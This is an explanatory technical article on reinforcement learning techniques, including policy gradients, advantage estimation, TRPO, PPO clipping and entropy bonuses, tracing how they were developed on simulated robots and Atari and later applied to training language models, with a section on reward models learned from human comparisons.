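# Techniques carried from continuous-control reinforcement learning into language-model training

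## How a policy learns from reward, in a simulated robot and in text

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that scores what it does. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers using it to train simulated robots and video-game players settled on a common set of tools. Some estimate how good an action was (generalized advantage estimation is the best known). Others limit how much one round of training can change the program (trust regions, and later clipping). From 2019, researchers used the same tools on language models, first to train them to give answers that people prefer, and then to make them better at mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Controlling a robot's joints is very different from choosing words, and some of the tools have worked better on language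 models than others.

The basic mathematics is the same in both settings, and a running robot is the easier place to learn it.

### A robot that learns to run

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics engine, software that computes how jointed bodies move and push against the ground. The company Roboti first developed it. Google DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*, opened its source code in May 2022. By then it had been a standard test bed for years.

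One of its best-known tasks is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-dimensional animal with nine body parts. Gymnasium's documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, describes the current version. Twenty times per simulated second, the program receives 17 numbers: eight positions, mostly joint angles, and nine velocities. It responds with six numbers between -1 and 1, which set the torques on the two thighs, two shins and two feet. It immediately receives a reward equal to the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A cheetah that moves at 2 metres per second with every torque at 0.5 therefore earns 2 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 1.85 for that step. The run always lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, whatever the animal does.

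In reinforcement learning terms, the 17 readings are the state and the six torques are the action. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. One complete run is a rollout, and the return from any point in it is the sum of the rewards still to come.

The policy here is a small neural network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trained HalfCheetah and six other MuJoCo tasks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For HalfCheetah, the network has fewer than 6,000 adjustable weights. It outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the software draws the actual torque at random from that curve. The randomness is useful because training can only reveal that a harder push works better if the policy sometimes pushes harder. The weights start at random values, so at first the cheetah only twitches.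 Training lasted one million steps per task, which for HalfCheetah is 1,000 rollouts, or about 14 hours of simulated time.

### From reward to a change in the weights

Training should change the weights so that the average return goes up. The obvious obstacle is that the reward comes out of a simulator, and the training software usually can't work backwards through the simulator to see how each weight affected it. The policy gradient gets around this:

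$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a score for how well the action turned out, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many rollouts. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that multiplying the direction by the score makes the action more likely when the score is positive and less likely when it is negative.

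The simulator disappears from the formula because its terms don't contain the policy's weights. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms remain when the sum is differentiated with respect to the weights. Computing the gradient therefore requires only states and rewards from the environment, and the method works for any policy that gives the probability of the actions it takes.

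The remaining choice is the score. The total reward for the rollout is valid but wasteful, because it credits a torque at step 900 for good running at step 10. Counting only the reward that comes after the action fixes this, but the score is still very noisy because hundreds of other actions also affected that later reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the noise gets worse as the task gets longer.

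A better score compares the action with what the policy would have achieved anyway. The value function $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the policy carries on as usual. $Q(s,a)$ is the same average when the policy takes action $a$ first. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the policy collects an average of another 40 points from some posture, and 42 when it starts with a particular push of the hind leg, that push has an advantage of 2. Schulman and colleagues say that using the advantage as the score gives almost the lowest possible noise. The true advantage is unknown, so researchers usually train a second network, the critic, to predict $V$, and estimate the advantage from its predictions.

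Robot researchers also tend to discount rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The 2015 paper treats discounting purely as a way to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, though it also makes the estimate slightly wrong on average.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

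The value function is one example of a baseline, a reference level that training subtracts from the reward. A case with two actions shows why subtracting a number from every reward doesn't change what the policy learns.

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B, and has a single weight $\theta$ that raises the probability of A, with $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely, and the direction term is +0.5 when the policy samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. The reward is 11 for A and 9 for B.

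| Action sampled | Reward | Gradient without a baseline | Gradient with a baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5 |
| Average | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns average 0.5, a small push towards A. Without the baseline, every sample differs from that average by 5, ten times the average itself, and half the samples push away from A. It would take 100 samples to bring the typical error down to 0.5, while one sample is enough with the baseline.

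Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not change the average, because the direction terms cancel. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever A gains B must lose, and the average of +0.5 and −0.5 is zero. The baseline therefore changes the average by $b \times 0$. Even a poor baseline such as 3 gives samples of 4 and −3, which still average 0.5. Subtracting the average reward removes all the noise in this example, but usually it only reduces it. If the policy already picks A 90% of the time, subtracting the average reward of 10.8 cuts the standard deviation of the samples from 2.76 to 0.48.

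The only condition is that the baseline must not depend on the action the policy just sampled. Schulman and colleagues prove that the baseline can be any function of the current state and of earlier states and actions. For language models, Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline for one response may use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, but not that response's own reward.

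### Entropy and KL divergence

Two more quantities come up constantly, and both describe the policy's probabilities without any reference to reward.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

A policy that splits evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.693 nats. At 90/10 the entropy is 0.325, and at 99/1 it is 0.056. At zero, the policy always chooses the same action, so it can no longer learn by trying others. Some researchers therefore add an entropy bonus to the objective, a small extra reward for more random choices.

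The entropy of a robot's bell curves depends only on their widths. In the code for *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's course on reinforcement learning, those widths do not depend on the state, so a cheetah trained with that code is equally random in every posture. A policy that chooses from a list of separate options does not have this restriction, and can be nearly deterministic in one state and highly random in the next.

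Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

If $P$ is 90/10 and $Q$ is 50/50, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

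KL divergence is used in two ways that are easy to confuse. A trust region uses it to compare the policy just before an update with the policy just after. A KL penalty uses it to compare the language model being trained with a reference model, a frozen copy usually made before reinforcement learning began.

### Writing as a series of actions

A language model needs little conversion to become a policy. Given some text, it already outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition, which a physics engine computes for the cheetah, just appends the token to the text, so the state and action completely determine the next state.

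Reward also works differently in text. In Han and Hu's formulation, every token receives zero reward except the one that marks the end of the response, which receives the score for the whole text. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values in language-model training, also ends the episode and gives the reward when the response reaches a length limit. The score might come from a network that predicts human preferences, or from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one.

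When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value function is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from a given point in its response. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24, and from its half-finished working it would reach 408 in 80% of attempts. It then fails to carry a digit, and its chance falls to 10%. The advantage of that token is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. This is just the change in value, because the next state is certain once the token is chosen and no reward has come in yet.

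Over a full response, these token advantages sum to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. If the model solves this prompt 60% of the time, the advantages sum to +0.4 for a correct response and −0.6 for a wrong one. A critic estimates each token's share of that total. The alternative, as Lambert describes it, is to skip the critic and give every token in the response the same score.

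Some researchers instead treat the whole response as one action, with the prompt as the only state. This view and the token view assign a response the same probability, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, the whole-response view has around 10^470 possible actions for a 100-token response, far too many to list. The token view, which matches the cheetah example, has only 50,000 options at each step but a longer episode.

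| | HalfCheetah | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | 17 positions and velocities | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | Six torques, each from −1 to 1 | One token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands |
| Policy's output | A bell curve for each torque | A probability for every token |
| Transition | Physics simulation | Append the token |
| Reward | At every step | Usually once, at the end |
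| Length of a rollout | 1,000 steps | Varies; 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens on hard reasoning problems |
| Discount | Usually just below 1 | Usually exactly 1 |
| Weights at the start | Random | Pretrained on a large body of text |

The discount is 1 because the reward applies to the response as a whole. Lambert argues that there is therefore no principled reason to give early tokens less credit than late ones.

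The last row of the table probably matters most. A randomly initialised network picking tokens from a list of 50,000 would essentially never write a correct proof, so it would have no reward to learn from. A pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Unlike the untrained cheetah, it also has abilities that training could damage, such as fluent grammar and general knowledge. Lambert gives this as the reason for the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model from moving too far from where it began while training raises the reward.

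## Advantage estimation, trust regions and clipping on simulated robots, 2015–2017

Using the policy gradient requires estimating each action's advantage and deciding how far to move the weights in the direction it gives. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and later at OpenAI worked on both problems between 2015 and 2017. They developed generalized advantage estimation (GAE) to estimate the advantage, and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) to limit how far the policy moves in one update.

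### Generalized advantage estimation

The quickest way to judge an action is to take one step and check whether things now look better or worse than the critic predicted. The one-step residual does this:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction, which may be wrong. Suppose the critic predicts 40 points from the cheetah's current posture. The cheetah pushes with its hind leg, earns 1.85, and lands in a posture from which the critic predicts 39.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the residual is 1.85 + 0.99 × 39.5 − 40, or about 0.96, so the push went slightly better than the critic predicted.

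This estimate is right on average if the critic is accurate. If it isn't, errors in its value for the next state bias the estimate. If the critic's value for a forward-leaning posture is 5 points too high, every action that leads there gets 4.95 points of undeserved credit, and collecting more data won't fix that. An error in $V(s_t)$ is harmless by comparison because it is the same whichever action the policy picks, so it works like any other baseline.

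One remedy is to wait longer before relying on the critic. The $k$-step estimate uses $k$ real rewards first:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

With $k = 100$, the critic's prediction of later rewards has a weight of only 0.37. But the estimate now includes 100 rewards that depend on 100 random choices of torque, so it is much noisier. The estimate also equals the discounted sum of $k$ one-step residuals, $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$, because each residual subtracts the prediction that the previous one added.

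GAE avoids choosing a single $k$. It averages all the estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ each time:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{k\ge 1} (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1}\,\hat{A}_t^{(k)}$$

The factor $(1-\lambda)$ makes the weights add up to 1. This looks expensive to compute, but it simplifies. The residual $\delta_t$ appears in every estimate, so its total weight is $(1-\lambda)(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = 1$. The next residual appears in every estimate except $\hat{A}_t^{(1)}$, which gives it a weight of $\gamma\lambda$. Continuing in the same way gives

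$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \,\delta_{t+l}$$

Software can compute this in one pass backward through the rollout, because each advantage equals the current residual plus $\gamma\lambda$ times the next advantage. Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to papers from 1998 and 2009. They contributed a more general analysis and evidence that the formula works with large neural networks.

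At $\lambda = 0$, GAE is the one-step residual, which has little noise but is fully subject to the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the estimate of the discounted gradient, but the estimate includes all the noise of the later rewards.

Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 add bias only when the critic is wrong. With a perfect critic, every residual after the current one averages to zero, so its weight affects only the noise. With an imperfect critic, the error at the next state has a weight of $\gamma(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the 5-point mistake about the leaning posture adds about 0.25 points of false credit, compared with 4.95 at $\lambda = 0$, although errors at later states add more.

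Discounting biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient even with a perfect critic, because it shrinks the delayed effects of an action. Effects delayed by much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps almost disappear. For the cheetah with $\gamma = 0.99$, this horizon is 100 steps, or 5 seconds, and a consequence 20 seconds later counts for less than 2% of its true size. This does little harm if the effect of a push dies out within a second or two.

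GAE has a shorter cut-off at about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, which is 17 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic makes this tolerable. Suppose a bad push will trip the cheetah three seconds later. If the critic's prediction drops immediately after the push, the residual for that push already contains the loss. If the prediction doesn't drop until much later, the push's advantage estimate omits most of the loss. This became a serious weakness once rollouts were written solutions of many thousands of tokens.

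### What the locomotion experiments found

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on three harder tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A two-legged robot with 33 state readings and 10 motors learned to run, a four-legged one learned to walk, and the two-legged robot also learned to get up from its back. The policy and the critic were separate networks, each with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. For comparison, some runs replaced the critic with the average return at each time step, which does not depend on the robot's posture.

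| Task | Best $\gamma$ | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.96–0.99 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Two-legged running | 0.99–0.995 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.995 (the only value tried) | 0.96 |
| Getting up | 0.995 (the only value tried) | 0.96 and 1 about equal |

The running robot learned a fast, stable gait after 1,000 batches of 50,000 steps, which amounted to 5.8 days of simulated time and took about two hours to compute on a 16-core machine. Relying on the critic after a single step ($\lambda = 0$) worked badly. On the getting-up task, a critic always helped, but using it only as a baseline worked about as well as GAE's blend. The evidence for an intermediate $\lambda$ is therefore good for running and balancing, but weaker for tasks in general.

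Schulman and colleagues updated the policy using the old critic before training the critic on the new returns. If they had trained the critic first and it had memorised the batch, every residual would have been zero and the policy would have had nothing to learn from.

### TRPO: how far can one update go?

A reinforcement-learning policy collects its own training data, so an update that is too large can degrade the data it learns from next. If one bad update teaches the simulated cheetah to flip onto its back, the next batch will mostly show it lying there. In ordinary supervised learning, a step that is too large does limited harm because the training data stay the same and later steps can correct it.

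Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, looked for a step size that could not make the policy worse. They started from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. If $\eta$ is a policy's expected discounted return, then for an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\tilde\pi$

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

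So the new policy is better if its actions have a positive total advantage, as measured against the old policy. The difficulty is that the average covers the states the new policy will visit, which nobody knows before running it. TRPO uses the states the old policy has already visited. The result is a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the true return:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\frac{\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\, A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

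The fraction is the probability ratio, which corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions. If the old policy picked an action 20% of the time and the new one would pick it 30% of the time, each sample of that action is weighted by 1.5. For torques, the ratio is the height of the new policy's bell curve at the sampled value divided by the height of the old policy's.

When the two policies are identical, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same gradient. A small enough step that raises one therefore raises the other. The main theorem of the paper limits the error for larger steps:

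$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi,\tilde\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. In one of the two proofs, both policies run side by side with the same random numbers, so that they choose different actions at no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. They are in the same state until they first disagree, and the surrogate accounts for that disagreement correctly. Errors come only from later disagreements, so they are proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the possible gain is proportional to $\alpha$. The gain therefore exceeds the error for small enough policy updates. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every round can never lower the true return if it knows the advantages exactly.

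Using the guarantee directly would limit updates to such small steps that training would take far too long. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600. An update with a maximum KL divergence of $D$ can raise the surrogate by at most $200\sqrt{D}$, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once $D$ passes about 0.000026.

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit, maximising the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ in all their locomotion experiments. That much divergence would change a policy's 50/50 choice to about 57/43, or move the mean of one torque's normal distribution by 0.14 standard deviations. They limited the average divergence because limiting it separately in every state is impractical. On cart-pole, where they could also test a limit on the maximum divergence,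 learning with that limit was somewhat slower but broadly similar.

Each update first finds a direction using a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. It uses ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method to avoid building a very large matrix. The algorithm then tries the largest step that these approximations predict will stay within the divergence limit, and shrinks it until the surrogate improves and the actual divergence is within the limit. Without this check, some steps were large enough to ruin the policy.

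Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a bound that uses the average divergence, which brings the theory closer to the algorithm. It limits the drop in return from one trust-region step to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma m/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $m$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 1,400$m$. But the identity above already limits the loss from any update to $m/(1-\gamma)$, or 100$m$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at the settings people used, and the case for trust regions depends on experiments.

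### Single path, vine and the results

TRPO also needs estimates of how good each action was, and Schulman and colleagues tried two ways of getting them. In the "single path" scheme, the policy runs from the start, and the estimate for each action is the discounted reward that followed it. In the "vine" scheme, the software picks states from earlier rollouts, returns the simulator to each one, tries several actions there, and follows each action with a short rollout. The short rollouts from a given state share random numbers, so differences between them mostly reflect the actions.

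Vine estimates are much less noisy for the same number of sampled actions, but need many more simulator calls. They also require resetting the system to an arbitrary state, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a physical robot. (With text it is trivial, since the state is just the text so far.)

Both schemes learned to make a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker move, with five runs of each. The most useful comparison is with the natural policy gradient, an older method that finds its update direction in the same way but uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of TRPO's fixed limit on divergence. Even with the best of several step sizes, it never produced a hopper or walker that moved forward. This is good evidence that a fixed limit on divergence works better than a fixed penalty coefficient, at least on these robots.

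TRPO also played seven Atari games from the screen image, with one run per game and mixed results. The vine scheme scored 7,732 on Q\*bert, compared with 1,952 for deep Q-learning, the best-known method for Atari at the time. On Breakout it scored only 34, compared with 168 for deep Q-learning.

### PPO and the clipped objective

TRPO is complicated to implement. It also doesn't work when the policy and critic share weights, or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to get reliability similar to TRPO's from ordinary gradient ascent. They also wanted to reuse each batch several times, because simulated experience takes time to collect.

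Reusing data creates a problem. After the first gradient step the policy is no longer the one that collected the batch, and each further pass pushes the same lucky actions higher. PPO removes the reward for doing this. With $r_t$ now standing for the probability ratio, its objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

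The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. What happens to a sample depends on the sign of its advantage and on whether its ratio is inside the band:

- **Positive advantage, inside the band.** The objective is the ordinary surrogate, and the gradient makes the action more likely.
- **Positive advantage, outside the band.** Above 1.2 the objective is flat, so the sample no longer pushes. Below 0.8 the action has become less likely despite being good, and the gradient still pulls it back up.
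- **Negative advantage, inside the band.** The gradient makes the action less likely.
- **Negative advantage, outside the band.** Below 0.8 the objective is flat. Above 1.2 a bad action has become more likely, and the gradient pushes it down at full strength.

Numbers make the role of the minimum clearer:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
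| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises the probability |
| +2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | Lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the probability |

Without the minimum, the objective would also be flat in the third and sixth rows, and PPO could not correct an action whose probability had moved the wrong way.

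Clipping removes the incentive to push probability ratios further outside the clipping range, but it doesn't keep them inside it. All ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large. On later steps, a sample's ratio can still drift when its own gradient is zero, because other samples change the same weights. In the PPO paper's example, the first update on the Hopper task, the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy, close to TRPO's limit. The code in *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of OpenAI's reinforcement learning course, also stops an update early if the approximate KL divergence grows too large.

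The clipping band is also relative to an action's probability under the old policy. An action with a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.001 can reach only 0.0012. This later caused problems for policies that choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties on seven MuJoCo tasks, training for one million steps on each with three random seeds. The penalty was proportional to the KL divergence between the policy before and after the update, with a weight $\beta$ that was either fixed or adaptive. The adaptive weight halved when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5, and doubled when it exceeded 1.5 times the target. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1, then averaged over all 21 runs.

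| Limit on the update | Settings | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, **0.82**, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, **0.74**, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, **0.72**, 0.69 |

Scores were far higher with some limit than with none, though much of the gap comes from one task, HalfCheetah. The policy trained on it without a limit scored far below the random policy. If the other six tasks averaged at least zero, the HalfCheetah score must have been −2.7 or lower.

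The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The scores for the best setting of each differ by 0.08, with three seeds per task and no error bars, and clipping at 0.3 did worse than the best version of either penalty. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt later noted in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that the usual choices in PPO, including clipping, rested on results from MuJoCo and Atari, and they identified three ways standard PPO fails outside those benchmarks. Clipping did have the advantage of simplicity, since it takes only a few lines of code and has no penalty weight to adjust.

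PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ also beat TRPO and four other methods on almost all the MuJoCo tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than ACER, a more complicated method that reuses old experience, but often finished with a lower score. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average in 28 games and PPO in 19.

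The appendix gives the settings that many later projects started from:

| Setting | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Steps collected before an update | 2,048 | 128 in each of 8 parallel games |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 3 |
| Samples per gradient step | 64 | 256 |
| Step size (Adam optimiser) | 0.0003 | 0.00025, falling to zero |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
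| Clipping $\epsilon$ | 0.2 (best of those tried) | 0.1, falling to zero |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | No bonus | 0.01 |

In HalfCheetah, 2,048 steps is just over two rollouts, and PPO takes 320 gradient steps on them before collecting more. When a batch ends in the middle of a rollout, the GAE sum stops there, and PPO uses the critic's prediction for the last state in place of all later rewards.

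### Where the entropy bonus came from

PPO's full objective can include an entropy bonus, which the paper credits to Ronald Williams's 1992 work on policy gradients and a 2016 paper from Google DeepMind. Williams and Peng had already tested the idea in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1991), using networks that made random on-or-off choices. Without such help, these networks tended to settle on local optima. A variant that also maximised entropy did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure, a result that Williams's 1992 paper attributes to the earlier study.

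The entropy bonus became standard through work on Atari games. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, which trains one policy from many copies of a game running in parallel. They found that adding entropy to the objective kept the policy from settling too early on a poor choice. They weighted the bonus at 0.01 on Atari, the value PPO later used, and at 0.0001 on simulated MuJoCo robots. This hundredfold difference is only a rough comparison, because rewards and entropies have different scales in the two settings.

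The PPO paper doesn't explain why it leaves out the entropy bonus on MuJoCo, but the form of the policy suggests a reason. An Atari policy assigns a probability to each joystick action. When it learns that one action is better, that action's probability rises and the entropy usually falls, because the same numbers determine both. The same happens when a language model learns that one token is better, because it also assigns a probability to each token.

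The bell curve from which a robot's torque is sampled has separate parameters for its mean and width, and its entropy depends only on the width. A simulated cheetah can therefore learn to push much harder without its actions becoming less random. TRPO's policies, and PPO's after them, used one learned width per torque across all states, so a lucky result in one posture could not stop exploration in that posture alone.

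Training also adjusts the width of the curve. Williams showed that a better-than-expected action narrows the curve if it is within one standard deviation of the centre and widens it if it is farther away. Worse-than-expected actions have the opposite effects. If reward rises steadily in one direction, these effects cancel on average, so the centre moves while the width stays about the same. Once the centre reaches a peak in reward, the curve narrows. The policy therefore tends to keep exploring while nearby actions would earn more reward, without an explicit exploration bonus.

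Learning the width (standard deviation) of a policy's action distribution can fail. In Williams's simulations, when rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the centre had reached a peak in the reward. PPO's critic provides a baseline, but Schulman and colleagues still set the standard deviation by hand for some harder tasks, lowering it from about 0.50 to 0.20 during training. In these tasks, a simulated humanoid ran, changed direction and got up while cubes hit it.

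## Rewards learned from human comparisons in MuJoCo and Atari, 2017–2018

The cheetah's reward is easy to write down because the simulator already computes its forward speed. Many goals have no simple formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a rough reward for either task, but a policy that maximises a rough reward often does something nobody wanted. Demonstrations don't always help, since people can't easily demonstrate movements for a body very unlike their own. Asking a person to score every action is impractical when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

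They solved this by training a second network, the reward predictor, on a small number of human judgements and using it to score everything else. Later work usually calls this network a reward model. Lambert treats the paper as the primary reference for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the idea of learning a reward from people is older. In TAMER, for example, people scored an agent's actions one after another.

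### Three processes running at once

Training consists of three processes that run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips from the policy's rollouts, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

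The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which made the software discard the pair. The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions for the cheetah said only that it should move right as fast as possible.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because their comparisons were more consistent. On the robot tasks, a predictor trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by the software. This was probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

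The clip length was a compromise. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and very short ones wasted time because people still had to work out what they were looking at.

### From comparisons to a reward

The predictor gives a reward to each step, but people judge whole clips. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. If $R(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

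$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

If the predictor gives the cheetah an average reward of 0.10 per step in clip A and 0.05 in clip B, the totals over a 1.5-second clip of 30 steps are 3.0 and 1.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to raise the probability it gives to people's actual answers, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability.

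People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. In the example, 82% becomes 79%. The change matters most when the clips' totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the penalty on the predictor is about 3 instead of 10, so a single mistake distorts the reward less.

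They also trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and selected those on which the three predictions differed most. These differences were only a rough measure of how informative an answer would be, and on some tasks selecting pairs this way did worse than picking them at random.

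### What changed in TRPO and A2C

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy on the predictor's rewards, but those rewards change during training because the predictor keeps learning. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which earlier work had used successfully with changing rewards. They used TRPO for the robots and A2C for Atari. A2C is a version of A3C in which the parallel copies of the game update the policy together.

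| Setting | Robots (TRPO) | Atari (A2C) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Advantage estimate | GAE with $\lambda$ = 0.97 | 5 steps per update |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for Swimmer) | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the predicted reward | 1 | 0.05 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

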